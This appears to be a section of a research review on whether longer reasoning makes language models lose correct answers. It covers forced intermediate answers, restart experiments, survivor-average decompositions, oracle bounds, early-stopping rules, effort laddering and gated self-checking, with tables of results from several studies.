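Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, found much lower loss rates on free-form mathematics using far fewer cuts. They forced an answer every 512 tokens and counted a loss when a model was correct at one of the first four cuts but wrong at the end. On the olympiad-level problems in OlympiadBench, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had a loss rate of 3.8% (95% interval 2.3% to 6.3%), even though it solved fewer than half of them. A free-form benchmark can therefore be hard for a model without producing a high loss rate. The two studies used different models, so the number of cuts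 may explain only part of the difference in loss rates.

Zhou, Rong and Lin cut the same 240 chains at different intervals to see how spacing affects the count of losses. They found five losses when they cut every 1,024 tokens, five at every 512, and seven at every 256. The chains were the same each time, so the two additional losses came from checking the answer more often. The counts are too small to estimate how fast the count rises as the interval shrinks.

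The phrase that forces the answer can also affect the result. Zhou, Rong and Lin cut 160 reasoning chains short and found that the model gave an answer without being forced in only 31% of cases. In those cases, the forced and unforced answers were both right or both wrong 85.7% of the time. In the other 14.3%, whether the model "had" the correct answer depended on how the researchers asked.

Another problem is that a model may continue to reason after the researchers end its trace. *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026) describes models that keep reasoning in the answer, often writing "Wait", and then write the end-of-reasoning marker a second time. In *Stop Spinning Wheels*, Wei, Pang and colleagues (2025) stopped Qwen3-32B after 1,000 tokens of reasoning on AIME 2024, and its answers averaged 5,803 tokens. When they stopped it after 2,000, its answers averaged 3,563 tokens. Accuracy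 was 56.7% both times. Answers this long reflect what the model can work out after the cut, so they don't show what it had concluded by then.

Ballon and colleagues read a single token as the answer, which leaves the model no room to reason further but can introduce errors. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell between the 90% cut and the full trace. They found that 27% of its traces contained the formatting command for a boxed answer, which made the model more likely to pick option A when forced to give a single letter. Some of its apparent losses therefore came from the way they read the answer.

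Caldarella and colleagues tested their procedure by running VL-Rethinker on MathVision with three random seeds, two forcing phrases and two models for extracting the answers. The point at which the model first answered correctly was similar across these variations, and so was final correctness. Changing the forcing phrase made the biggest difference. The agreement suggests that the results don't depend heavily on the wording, but it doesn't rule out luck, because a model will find roughly the same questions hard in every run and guess on those.

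### What happens between the correct answer and the wrong one

For the 4,842 in-chain losses in their picture benchmarks, Caldarella and colleagues looked for the mistake that followed the last correct answer. They gave another model, Qwen3.6-35B, the trace up to that point and the complete trace, and had it assign the new mistake to one of three types:

- Visual errors, such as misreading a diagram or miscounting objects. In one example, a model correctly counted six missing bricks, then misread one side of the picture and answered five.
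- Calculation errors. One model first gave an angle correctly as 65°, then worked out that 2x = 23° and concluded that x was 61°.
- Logical errors, including contradictions and changes of answer without any new evidence. One model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared, then changed its answer to herring, although its own explanation stated that herring would increase.

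Calculation errors made up between 0% and 20.6% of losses and were not the most common type for any model on any benchmark. Logical errors made up more than half of the losses on MathVerse for four of the five models, including 70.9% for R1-VL. Visual errors made up a larger share on benchmarks that depend on perception, reaching 73.8% for ThinkLite-VL on MathVision.

The low share of calculation errors suggests that checking the arithmetic would prevent few of these losses. The share of logical errors is harder to interpret. A change of answer without new evidence counts as a logical error, but a model that had been guessing all along would produce the same kind of trace. The judge had to find a mistake after the last correct answer and was not asked whether the earlier reasoning was sound. Its labels therefore describe how the text changed, and in many cases the model may not have had a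 sound solution before the change.

Wei and colleagues make a stronger claim about GPQA, based on reading Qwen3-32B's output by hand. They report that its errors seldom came from the initial reasoning and mostly appeared during later reflection, after a correct first inference. Zhou, Rong and Lin cite the paper as evidence that models abandon correct answers. However, Wei and colleagues don't say how many traces they read or how many errors of each kind they found.

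Their accuracy figures also fit poorly with the claim that reflection causes most of the errors. Qwen3-32B got 30.5% of GPQA questions wrong. If most of those errors had followed a correct first answer, stopping at that answer would have raised accuracy from 69.5% to about 85% or more. The researchers built a stopping rule to detect when the model completes its first full line of reasoning, and it raised accuracy to 71.2%. The rule may often stop in the wrong place, but a gain of less than two points is weak support for the claim. On AIME, they found that reflection often changed nothing. In one case, Qwen3 suggested 24 as a tentative answer, then went over the problem 16 more times and got 24 each time.

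## Restarting the model from a correct answer, and following the same chains

When a reasoning trace passes through a correct answer but ends with a wrong one, it is hard to tell whether the model abandoned a good solution or had reached the correct answer by luck. To find out, Zhou, Rong and Lin took points where a model had a correct intermediate answer and restarted it several times from each. They also followed fixed groups of chains as the budget grew, and found that one common type of accuracy curve can fall even while the underlying answers improve.

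### Four continuations from each of 379 points

The main experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MATH-500. The model wrote one chain per problem, up to 4,096 tokens long, and the researchers forced an intermediate answer every 512 tokens without altering the chain. If any of the first four answers was correct, they used the earliest correct one as a restart point, which gave 379 points. The selection did not depend on how each chain ended, so it did not favour chains that ended in a wrong answer.

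From each point, the model wrote four new continuations. Each began with the exact text written up to that point and could use the rest of the 4,096 tokens. The intermediate answer was correct at every point, so every continuation that ended wrong was a loss. Continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.2 to 5.2), or about 55 losses in 1,516 continuations. On problems at levels 3 to 5, accuracy fell by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

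The losses were not spread evenly. The last column below shows what to expect if every point had the same 3.6% risk.

| Continuations that lost the answer | Points observed | Points expected at equal risk |
|---|---|---|
| None of 4 | 348 | 327 |
| 1 of 4 | 18 | 49 |
| 2 or 3 of 4 | 10 | 3 |
| All 4 | 3 | 0 |

At most points, continuing was practically harmless. At a few, the model usually lost the answer.

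Losses were similarly concentrated in a few problems when the model started over from the beginning. The researchers had it write eight new chains for each of the 367 problems at levels 3 to 5. In 100 of the 2,936 chains (3.4%), the model had a correct answer within 2,048 tokens but ended with a wrong one. These 100 chains came from 57 problems, and 40 of them came from just ten. If every problem had carried the same risk, the chains would have come from about 89 problems. Only about a quarter of the variation was between problems, and the rest was between chains on the same problem, so a list of risky problems would predict losses only roughly.

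### Bad luck or a bad position

The original chains had ended wrong at 12 of the 379 points. New continuations from those 12 points kept the correct answer only 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% at the other 367. If the original wrong endings had been pure bad luck, the two rates would have been about the same. The 12 points are 3% of the total but account for 25 of the roughly 55 losses. The comparison works like split-sample selection, because the points were selected by their original endings and measured with new continuations.

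An earlier experiment on the same 12 points used eight continuations each. At six points, the model kept the correct answer in two or fewer of the eight. At the other six, it kept the answer in at least six, including two points where it kept it in all eight. So about half of the original losses seem to come from positions where continuing lowered the chance of being right, while the others were mostly bad luck. Eight continuations give only a rough estimate for any one point, since even zero out of eight is compatible with a true chance of up to 32%.

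Rerunning the whole question would not separate these cases as well, because the model would have to find the correct answer again and might take a route that avoids the original difficulty. In reruns by Zhou, Rong and Lin, when one chain had lost a correct answer, other chains on the same problem also lost one 23.8% of the time, compared with 2.1% when the first chain had kept its answer. When the model instead continued from the exact point where it had been correct, it lost the answer 52.1% of the time. Some of the risk therefore comes from the text the model has already written, which a rerun discards.

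A restart still can't show whether the model had good reasons for its correct answer. The researchers took the most probable answer at each of the 12 points. When they instead sampled 16 answers per point, 80% were correct on average, but at two points only 38% were, so the model's answers there were already unstable before it continued.

In many of the losses, the model also doesn't finish. In the eight-continuation experiment, only 11 of the 96 continuations from the 12 points ended on their own before the token cap, compared with 68 of 96 in a group matched on difficulty and position. The researchers forced an answer from the rest. In a still earlier version, they allowed 4,096 further tokens but did not force an answer at the end. In that version, 16% of the continuations ended correctly and 76% ran out of tokens without answering. On one problem, the model was correct in 2 of 16 continuations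 without a forced answer and in 8 of 8 with one. It had not abandoned the correct answer on that problem, but without forcing, a user would usually have received no answer.

Correct answers also tend to be more stable than wrong ones. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts finished chains partway through and has the model rewrite the rest. The model reached its original final answer again more often when that answer was correct, which fits the 98.0% rate at most of the restart points.

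### Being right now and ending right

Whether more reasoning helps at a given point depends on two probabilities. One is the chance that the answer is correct if the model stops now, which Zhou, Rong and Lin call the commitment. The other is the chance that the final answer will be correct if the model continues, which they call the verdict. Stopping improves accuracy only when the commitment is higher than the verdict.

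In their example, two chains each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but if the model stopped now, one would have a 75% chance of being correct and the other 25%. Stopping gains 25 points on the first chain and loses 25 on the second, so the chance of ending correctly isn't enough to decide whether to stop. The chance of being correct now isn't enough either. If it is 75%, that is a reason to stop when the chance of ending correctly is 50%, but a reason to continue when that chance is 95%.

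Researchers often estimate only the end chance. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) calls it the "potential" of a partial chain and estimates it from new continuations. Following this number along a chain cannot show whether continuing does harm, because an accurate forecast already reflects everything that may happen later. Suppose the end chance is 50% now and will be either 70% or 30% after the next step. If the 50% forecast is accurate, those two outcomes must be equally likely. Statisticians call a quantity a martingale when, as here, its expected next value equals its current value.

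The stop-now chance has no such restriction. If it is 75% now and we expect it to fall by 10 points in the next step and by 15 in the last one, the end chance is 50%. In general,

stop-now chance − end chance = expected total fall in the stop-now chance from here to the end

so comparing immediate answers with new continuations from the same point measures how much harm is still to come.

When researchers select chains by their outcome, the average trend in the chance of a correct final answer becomes predictable. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* proves that this chance rises on average over the course of chains that end correctly. By the same reasoning, it falls on average in chains that end wrong. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) found such a fall after cutting failed chains by Qwen3-4B on AIME 2026 at ten points each and sampling 16 continuations from every cut. In the examples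 plotted, the model often succeeded from the early cuts, but its success rate dropped sharply at later ones. This drop can help locate where a chain went wrong, but it is little evidence of how often chains go wrong, because some decline was bound to appear in chains that had all failed.

The 3.6-point loss avoids that problem but is one-sided in another way, because a model that starts from a correct answer can only keep it or lose it. Of the 2,936 complete chains, 100 lost an early correct answer, while 249 had no correct answer by 2,048 tokens but ended correctly, so continuing helped more chains than it hurt.

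Zhou, Rong and Lin also found a way to lower the model's chance of being correct if it had to answer immediately, with little effect on its chance if it continued reasoning. At 90 of the restart points, they inserted a sentence in which the model appeared to notice a mistake and change its answer to a specific wrong one. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model was correct only 32.2% of the time and gave the planted answer 64.4% of the time. When it continued reasoning, it ended correctly in 93.6% of cases, compared with 94.4% at the same points without the insertion.

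A milder insertion expressed doubt about the previous step without suggesting another answer. When the model had to answer immediately after it, the answer was correct at 91.7% of the 96 points tested. When the model continued reasoning, it ended with the correct answer 95.8% of the time with the doubt and 94.8% without it, a difference well within the margin of error. For this model, one expression of doubt in the middle of a chain did no measurable harm. The experiment didn't test repeatedly adding "Wait" after a model has finished.

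### An average that falls while answers improve

Earlier sections described average accuracy rising while a model starts missing questions it used to answer correctly. The average can also fall without accuracy dropping on any question, if it covers different chains at each budget. A survivor average covers different chains because it includes only those still running at each length.

Suppose ten chains are still running at 2,000 tokens:

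| Chains | Correct at 2,000 tokens | Correct at 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 that finish before 3,000 tokens | 5 | no longer included |
| 5 that are still running at 3,000 tokens | 2 | 3 |
| Survivor average | 7 of 10, or 70% | 3 of 5, or 60% |

The average falls by 10 points, although one chain improved and none got worse. The five chains that kept running were 40% accurate at 2,000 tokens and later reached 60%, a change of +20 points within the same chains. Dropping the five finished chains lowered the average at 2,000 tokens from 70% to 40%, a change of −30 points from composition, which combines with the +20 to give the observed −10.

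The same step works for any two budgets. Call the smaller one T and the larger one T′. Adding and subtracting the accuracy at T of the chains that reach T′ gives

change in survivor average = (accuracy at T′ of chains reaching T′ − their accuracy at T) + (their accuracy at T − accuracy at T of all chains then running)

The first bracketed term compares the same chains at two lengths, so it equals gains minus losses as a share of those chains. The second depends only on which chains have finished.

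In the 1.5B model's original chains, the survivor average fell from 56.7% at 2,048 tokens to 51.8% at 2,560. At 2,048 tokens, 270 chains were still running, and 153 of them had a correct answer. Over the next 512 tokens, 48 chains finished, 46 of which had been correct. Among the 222 that kept running, the number of correct answers rose from 107 to 115. The average fell because the chains that finished, nearly all of which had been correct, were no longer counted in it.

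From 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, the survivor average fell by 8.3 points. Within the same chains it rose by 8.5 points (95% interval +2.1 to +14.5), but the change in composition lowered it by 16.8 points. The table also gives results for other models, all on MATH-500 unless marked.

| Model | Change in survivor average | Within the same chains | From composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
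| DeepSeek 7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, OlympiadBench | −4.4 | +7.3 | −11.7 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens | −28.6 | +7.9 | −36.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

The within-chain change was positive in all eleven configurations tested, from +7.3 to +20.0 points. But for the range up to 16,384 tokens, the interval of −4.4 to +21.8 includes zero, so that result is not clear evidence of improvement. Qwen3.5-2B was the only model whose survivor average rose, so there was no decline to explain. Its composition change was close to zero, possibly because few of its chains finished in that range.

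The longer run also allows a comparison of two token caps on the same 367 chains. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, 75.7% ended correctly and 2.5% had lost an early correct answer. With a cap of 16,384, the figures were 80.9% and 3.3%. At the higher cap, about 19 more chains ended correctly and about three more lost an early correct answer.

Accuracy can rise within the same chains even if some of them lose a correct answer, because the change is a net figure. Zhou, Rong and Lin also go too far when they say that the declining curves in the literature come largely from which chains remain. That can explain a decline only where the set of chains changes. Every question stayed in the average when Gema and colleagues set larger budgets for the counting tasks, and in Ghosal and colleagues' experiments with repeated "Wait"s, so those declines need another explanation.

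### Sorting chains by their natural length

Lower accuracy among longer responses also doesn't show that length caused the errors if the model stops on its own, because it may write more on harder questions. Suppose a model uses 1,000 tokens on easy questions and gets 90% right, and uses 4,000 on hard ones and gets 50% right. Accuracy falls with length even if every hard question needed all 4,000 tokens.

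Zhou, Rong and Lin found a steep decline of this kind. Accuracy fell by 9.1 points for every extra 512 tokens with the 1.5B model and by 8.6 with the 7B. Comparing only problems of the same MATH-500 level barely changed this, so differences between levels were not the main cause. Most of the decline came from the token cap. Chains that hit the cap made up most of the longest groups, and were 41% of all chains for the 1.5B model and 37% for the 7B. Among chains that finished on their own, accuracy fell by only 2.4 points per 512 tokens for the 1.5B model and 1.1 for the 7B, and the 7B decline was not statistically significant. Even the remaining decline may come from harder problems within a level, or from early confusion that makes a chain both long and wrong.

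Zhou and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to support their budget-forcing results. They also searched 312 responses of more than 8,000 tokens for phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider". The 71% of responses that contained at least one such phrase had 12% lower accuracy than the rest. A model that is struggling will reconsider more often, so this comparison has the same weakness as sorting by length.

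Reviews can make such evidence look more uniform than it is. The 2026 survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* reports that studies consistently find accuracy rising and then falling with length, and that wrong answers often have longer chains. Its citations for the rise and fall include Gema and colleagues and Ghosal and colleagues, who varied the budget directly, as an experiment must to show that more reasoning lowered accuracy. It also cites a 2025 study by Su and colleagues that instead ordered separately sampled responses by length.

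### Why loss rates within a chain run from 2% to 33%

When Zhou, Rong and Lin checked models' answers every 512 tokens, the models lost an early correct answer in about 2% to 4% of chains. Caldarella and colleagues found losses of 20% to 33% on text-only questions. The figures differ partly because the researchers counted different things.

The definition of a loss can change the rate severalfold for the same chains. Of the 1.5B model's 367 original chains, 10 (2.7%) had a correct answer within 2,048 tokens but ended wrong. Requiring two correct answers in a row lowers the count to 8 (2.2%). Counting every change from correct to wrong at any point raises it to 40 (10.9%), because most of those chains later recovered. The same three definitions give 3.4%, 1.1% and 9.9% for the 7B model.

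More frequent checks also find more losses. When the researchers used only every second intermediate answer, the number of losses fell from 10 to 9 for the 1.5B model but from 9 to 3 for the 7B model. Caldarella and colleagues checked an AIME problem hundreds of times, starting before any reasoning, whereas Zhou, Rong and Lin first checked after 512 tokens. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found about three changes of answer per trace on multiple-choice and numeric questions, each soon reversed, so checking at every step can catch a correct answer that appears only briefly.

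A third study helps connect the two sets of results. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They cut each chain about every 256 tokens and sampled 16 answers at every cut. For each chain, they subtracted the share of correct answers at the end from the highest share at any cut.

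| Benchmark | Accuracy with full reasoning, % | Drop from best point to end, points |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 94.6 | 1.8 |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 67.2 | 4.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 62.1 | 12.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 63.2 | 17.0 |

The small drop on MATH-500 agrees well with the low rates found by Zhou, Rong and Lin. It was small even though the models did 79% of their reasoning on that benchmark after the best point, which gave them plenty of opportunity to abandon correct answers.

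The drop exaggerates the harm because it is measured from the highest of many noisy measurements, which is partly high by luck. A model that guessed among four options at every point in a chain, with 22 cuts (about the average for GPQA) and 16 answers at each, would get about 47% of answers correct at its luckiest cut, compared with 25% at the end. The measured drop would be about 22 points, although the model's underlying accuracy never changed. Guan and colleagues demonstrate the bias by recalculating their results with fewer answers per cut. The average drop over all benchmarks rose from 9.0 points with 16 answers to 9.9 with eight and 11.1 with four.

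With only one answer per cut, their measure becomes the loss rate used by Caldarella and colleagues, because a single correct answer at any cut puts the best point at 100%. This version is the most affected by luck, which explains much of why Caldarella and colleagues' rates are so much higher. Their AIME figures may also rest on very few questions. All the percentages for Qwen3 are multiples of one twelfth, and all those for InternS1 are multiples of one eighteenth. The two loss rates of 33.3% could therefore come from as few as four lost answers for Qwen3 and six for InternS1.

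Answer format matters too, but in the opposite direction from the one Caldarella and colleagues suggest. Guan and colleagues used the same six models and the same procedure on AIME, which is free-form, and GPQA, which is multiple-choice. Final accuracy was similar, but the drop was more than three times as large on GPQA. Lucky guesses would produce this pattern, though the two benchmarks also cover different subjects. Programming tasks still show a large drop, even though they have no answer options to guess from. Luck can raise the best point there too, because a model writing a program from the same notes may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

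The choice of model makes a smaller but clear difference. In Guan and colleagues' tests of DeepSeek models distilled from R1, the average drop was 13.4 points at 7 billion parameters, 9.5 at 14 billion and 8.9 at 32 billion. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey that includes its own tests, also found that how often errors follow a correct answer varies considerably across benchmarks and models.

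The restarts are the best evidence that some of these losses are more than luck, but they cover only mathematics and one model with 1.5 billion parameters. Zhou, Rong and Lin's wider set of loss rates and decompositions includes no model larger than 8 billion parameters. The AIME 2024 problems were too hard for a trial on them to be informative. The 1.5B model lost no correct answers in 120 chains, but only 12 chains had a correct answer early enough to count, so the true loss rate among such chains could be as high as about 25%. Zhou, Rong and Lin ran no restarts on GPQA, where the drop within chains is largest, and it remains unclear how much of that drop comes from guessing.

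## How much accuracy could be recovered

If longer reasoning makes a model fail questions it could otherwise answer, a rule that prevents those failures should raise its score, so the gains from such rules are evidence of how large the losses are. Researchers have tried stopping the reasoning early, choosing an effort setting for each task, and re-checking only selected answers. They often compare these rules with an oracle, a hypothetical rule that knows the right answers and always makes the best choice.

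### What an oracle's gain includes

Suppose a model answers every question once at low effort and once at high effort, and an oracle picks the correct answer whenever either run has one. The oracle improves on the high-effort run for exactly the questions that only the low-effort run answered correctly, so its gain in accuracy over the high-effort run equals the observed loss rate. No rule for choosing between the two answers can gain more.

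This upper limit also includes gains from luck. In the earlier example with 200 questions, the model went from correct to incorrect on about 16 of them between two identical runs. An oracle choosing between those runs would raise accuracy by 7.9 points. The effect grows with the number of runs. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task at each of five settings, at least one of the five runs succeeds 97% of the time. Nothing about the task predicts which run will succeed, so a practical rule can't achieve this gain unless it can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

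### Stopping the reasoning early

Zhou, Rong and Lin tested stopping rules on reasoning chains they had already recorded, with an intermediate answer every 512 tokens. Their oracle stops a chain at its first correct intermediate answer, or lets it run to the end if none is correct. The table compares the oracle with three practical rules on MATH-500 problems.

| Rule | 1.5B model: accuracy, % | Tokens | 7B model: accuracy, % | Tokens |
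|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop early | 77.3 | 2,808 | 77.5 | 3,015 |
| Oracle | 79.1 | 1,713 | 80.0 | 1,836 |
| Stop when a trained predictor expects the answer to get worse | 74.5 | 2,624 | 73.8 | 2,767 |
| Stop when two answers in a row agree | 65.5 | 1,625 | 61.3 | 1,535 |
| Vote among the intermediate answers | 71.8 | 3,087 | 65.0 | 3,315 |

The oracle's gains of 1.8 and 2.5 points come from two chains per model, out of 110 and 80. The researchers conclude that early stopping could add at most about two points, which is probably a little low. In the full sets, 3.5% of the 1.5B model's chains and 3.4% of the 7B model's had a correct intermediate answer but a wrong final one, and the oracle would recover all of these. The restart experiment, which depends less on how a single chain happened to end, implies a gain of about 2.9 points for the 1.5B model.

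None of the practical rules came close to recovering this much accuracy. The researchers replayed 44 configurations on the 1.5B chains and 21 on the 7B chains, and none raised accuracy while using fewer tokens. On the 1.5B chains, the rules that saved tokens lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 45.5 points. Some methods that sample several complete answers improved accuracy but used three to five times as many tokens.

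Very few chains lose a correct answer, so such rules can save only a few. The trained predictor missed both of the chains in which the 1.5B model would have lost a correct answer, and it raised a false alarm on 13% of the chains that were correct early and stayed correct. A false alarm does no harm if the current answer is correct. But stopping a chain whose answer is still wrong gives up the chance of a later correction, and late corrections were more common than losses.

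The replay wasn't a fair test of every method. Two of the rules normally check after each reasoning step, but they never triggered at their published settings because the recorded answers were too far apart. The researchers also couldn't replay rules that depend on token probabilities because they had not saved them.

Caldarella and colleagues report much larger gains from an oracle that stops at the first correct answer. It gained nearly 10 points on average across their picture benchmarks and models. On text-only questions, it raised Qwen3's accuracy by 22.1 points on GPQA and 33.3 on AIME 2025. These gains equal the in-chain loss rates from the earlier section, because the oracle recovers every question that the model answered correctly at some point but got wrong at the end.

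The two oracles therefore differ for the same reasons as the loss rates, mainly because Caldarella and colleagues checked more often and left more room for lucky guesses. On AIME, their oracle stopped Qwen3 after about 30 lines on average, and an answer that early may often be a good guess from partial work. The models and questions also differed, so some of the gap may be real.

Caldarella and colleagues tested a practical version of the rule, stopping their picture-reading models once the answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps. Waiting for five steps cut the average trace from 17.2 steps to 8.9 and accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. Waiting for two cut them to 5.1 steps and 63.2%. Stopping early saved a lot of reasoning with a modest loss of accuracy, but on average it recovered none of the ten points.

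The researchers also report that the five-step rule raised the rate of in-chain losses from 10.1% to 18.4%. That can't be right if the shortened traces are the beginnings of the full ones. The full traces contained a correct answer on 76.6% of questions (66.5% + 10.1%), so a rule with 64.3% accuracy could have lost at most 12.3% of questions. The two rates may have different denominators, or the researchers may have generated new traces.

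### Letting the model choose its effort

A user could also avoid losses by choosing the right effort setting for each task. Sun and colleagues had models make this choice. They gave each model the task description and the available settings, and told it that thinking longer costs more but can decide whether a hard task succeeds. They then asked it to estimate the lowest setting at which it could still solve the task, and to reply with only that setting, without attempting the task.

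Letting the models choose their own settings had no consistent advantage over assigning settings at random. On the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, for example, Kimi K3 solved 79.5% of tasks either way, and using its own choices cost 3.1% less.

One likely reason is that a task description often doesn't reveal how hard the task is. An agent may discover only halfway through that a program won't install or that a bug has a second cause. Even a better judge of difficulty couldn't predict reversals caused by chance, which could account for most of the reversals between settings. If a model is equally likely to solve a task at medium and high effort, no description can show which run will succeed.

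### Starting low and moving up after a failure

Sun and colleagues had more success with a rule that waits for the result. It runs the task at the lowest reasoning setting, checks the outcome, and makes one fresh attempt at the highest setting if the first has failed. They call this naïve laddering. On Terminal-Bench it raised the success rate of all eight models and lowered the cost for four of them:

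| Model | Always highest setting, % solved | Lowest, then highest, % solved | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 83.0 | 88.6 | −17.4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 74.2 | 82.0 | −4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.1 | 83.0 | −8.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 73.0 | 84.3 | −30.5% |

For the other four models, cost rose by between 8.2% (GPT-5.6-luna) and 88.3% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash). The median savings were 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro.

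The paper emphasises that laddering matched or beat the highest setting for every model on every benchmark, a result this analysis guaranteed. The researchers reconstructed the rule's results from existing runs instead of running it live, so its gain equals the observed losses between the two settings, like the oracle's gain at the start of this section. For GPT-5.6-sol, 5.6 points is five tasks.

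Comparing laddering with the highest setting also overstates the gain from laddering, because that setting wasn't always the best. GPT-5.6-sol solved 85.4% of the tasks at high effort, so laddering beat its best fixed setting by about three points. Kimi K3's gain shrinks from 11.3 points to 3.4 when laddering is compared with that model's best fixed setting.

Reversing the order would solve the same tasks, so starting low matters only for cost. If c is the average cost of a run and a is the success rate at low effort, laddering is cheaper when

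c(low) + (1 − a) × c(highest) < c(highest), or c(low) < a × c(highest)

provided that the retried tasks cost about as much as the others. A model that solves three quarters of its tasks at low effort saves money if a low-effort run costs less than three quarters of a high-effort one. The saving grows for most models if the user's waiting time counts as a cost. With an hour of waiting priced at the average US wage of $33.54, GPT-5.6-sol's saving rises to 26.3%, although Kimi K3's falls to 19.6%.

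### Why the rule needs a reliable checker

The benchmark's own tests determined both whether to retry and the final score, so the checker was perfect by definition. A checker in ordinary use makes mistakes, which can cancel the gain.

Let L be the number of tasks that low effort solves and the highest setting fails, and G the number for which the reverse is true. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects a share r of the low-effort successes among the L tasks, and wrongly accepts a share f of the low-effort failures among the G tasks. Compared with always using the highest setting, laddering then gains

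L × (1 − r) − G × f

tasks. For GPT-5.6-sol on Terminal-Bench, L is 5 and G is about 10. If the checker never rejects a correct result but accepts half of the incorrect ones, the whole gain disappears. For Claude Sonnet 5, with L of 6 and G of about 22, accepting a little over a quarter of them is enough. Above that rate, a user would do better to pay for extra-high effort every time.

Software projects with thorough tests may meet this standard. Many other tasks have no comparable check, and the agent's own assessment is a poor substitute. For example, GPT-5.6-sol approved an output that failed the benchmark's numerical requirement.

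### A second attempt at the same setting

Laddering gives the model two attempts, while the highest setting alone gives it one. To separate the benefit of changing the effort from the benefit of trying again, Sun and colleagues used the four runs per task and setting in the DeepSWE data to calculate how often at least one of two attempts succeeds. They counted the cost of the second attempt only when the first failed.

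| Model | Two at lower setting: solved, % | Cost per task | Lower, then higher: solved, % | Cost per task | Two at higher setting: solved, % | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8 | $0.03 | 57.1 | $0.31 | 70.6 | $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7 | $0.61 | 64.6 | $1.69 | 72.0 | $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6 | $1.69 | 76.8 | $3.80 | 79.9 | $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8 | $3.81 | 59.0 | $10.99 | 64.2 | $17.61 |
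| GLM-5.2 | 52.7 | $4.78 | 57.5 | $5.50 | 61.5 | $6.14 |

The settings are low and extra-high, except for GLM-5.2, which uses high and max. For all five models, two attempts at the higher setting solved more tasks than laddering.

Much of the Terminal-Bench gains, and perhaps all of them, seems to come from making a second attempt, not from using low effort for it. If low effort could often solve tasks that the highest setting can't, a low-effort run would solve more of the failed tasks than another high-effort run, but on DeepSWE it solved fewer. A few tasks may still suit low effort better, since the averages would hide them.

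Terminal-Bench has no repeated runs, but Wang's approximation gives a rough estimate of how many tasks a second attempt at the highest setting would add. The gain from repeating a setting equals its noise floor, which is about six tasks for GPT-5.6-sol, eight for Claude Sonnet 5 and nine for Kimi K3. Laddering gained five, six and ten tasks respectively. These numbers are close enough that chance could account for nearly everything laddering recovered.

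Laddering can still be worth using because it is cheaper. With GPT-5.6-sol on DeepSWE, it cost 37% less than two extra-high attempts, and its success rate was 3.1 percentage points lower. With GLM-5.2, it saved only 10%, and its success rate was four points lower.

### Re-checking selected answers

Without an outside checker, a model can check its own work, but it may change a correct answer. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip and colleagues measured both helpful fixes, where a wrong answer becomes correct, and harmful flips, where a correct answer becomes wrong. Qwen3-4B first attempted each problem with a limit of 4,096 tokens. When a second call was used, the model had to run at least two checks on its answer, such as substituting it back into the equations, and keep the answer if it passed.

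A separate program called the gate decides which answers get this second call. It uses information available at the time, including whether the attempt hit its token limit and how many tokens it used, to predict whether checking will fix the answer. The researchers trained the gate on 2,000 mathematics problems and set its threshold before testing it on other benchmarks. The table shows the version with the highest MATH-500 accuracy, in which a small language model also reads the problem and the attempt. The fixes can be calculated from the change in accuracy and the flips.

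| Benchmark and policy | Answers checked, % | Accuracy, % | Fixes, % | Flips, % | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, no checking | 0 | 59.0 | – | – | 4,313 |
| MATH-500, check every answer | 100 | 75.5 | 18.7 | 2.2 | 8,125 |
| MATH-500, check selected answers | 48.2 | 76.3 | 18.3 | 1.0 | 7,104 |
| MATH-500, first attempt up to 8,192 tokens | 0 | 76.0 | – | – | 5,124 |
| GSM8K, no checking | 0 | 93.40 | – | – | 1,180 |
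| GSM8K, check every answer | 100 | 93.40 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2,932 |
| GSM8K, check selected answers | 3.0 | 94.47 | 1.07 | 0 | 1,335 |
| GSM8K, first attempt up to 8,192 tokens | 0 | 94.54 | – | – | 1,157 |

Compared with checking every answer, selective checking on MATH-500 missed fixes worth 0.4 points of accuracy but avoided flips worth 1.2 points, or about six of the 500 problems. It also used 26.8% fewer checking tokens. The reduction in flips was statistically significant, but the 0.8-point gain in accuracy was not (p = 0.10). On GSM8K, the gate left 97% of the answers alone. It eliminated the observed flips, used 91.2% fewer checking tokens and scored 1.06 points higher than checking every answer, a statistically significant difference.

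Selective checking avoided only flips that checking itself would have caused. Most of the accuracy it recovered came from unfinished attempts. On MATH-500, 45.4% of first attempts reached the token limit, and only 11.9% of those were correct. Selective checking raised their accuracy to 49.1%, which accounts for 16.9 of the 17.3 points gained over no checking. Among finished attempts, accuracy rose from 98.2% to 98.9%.

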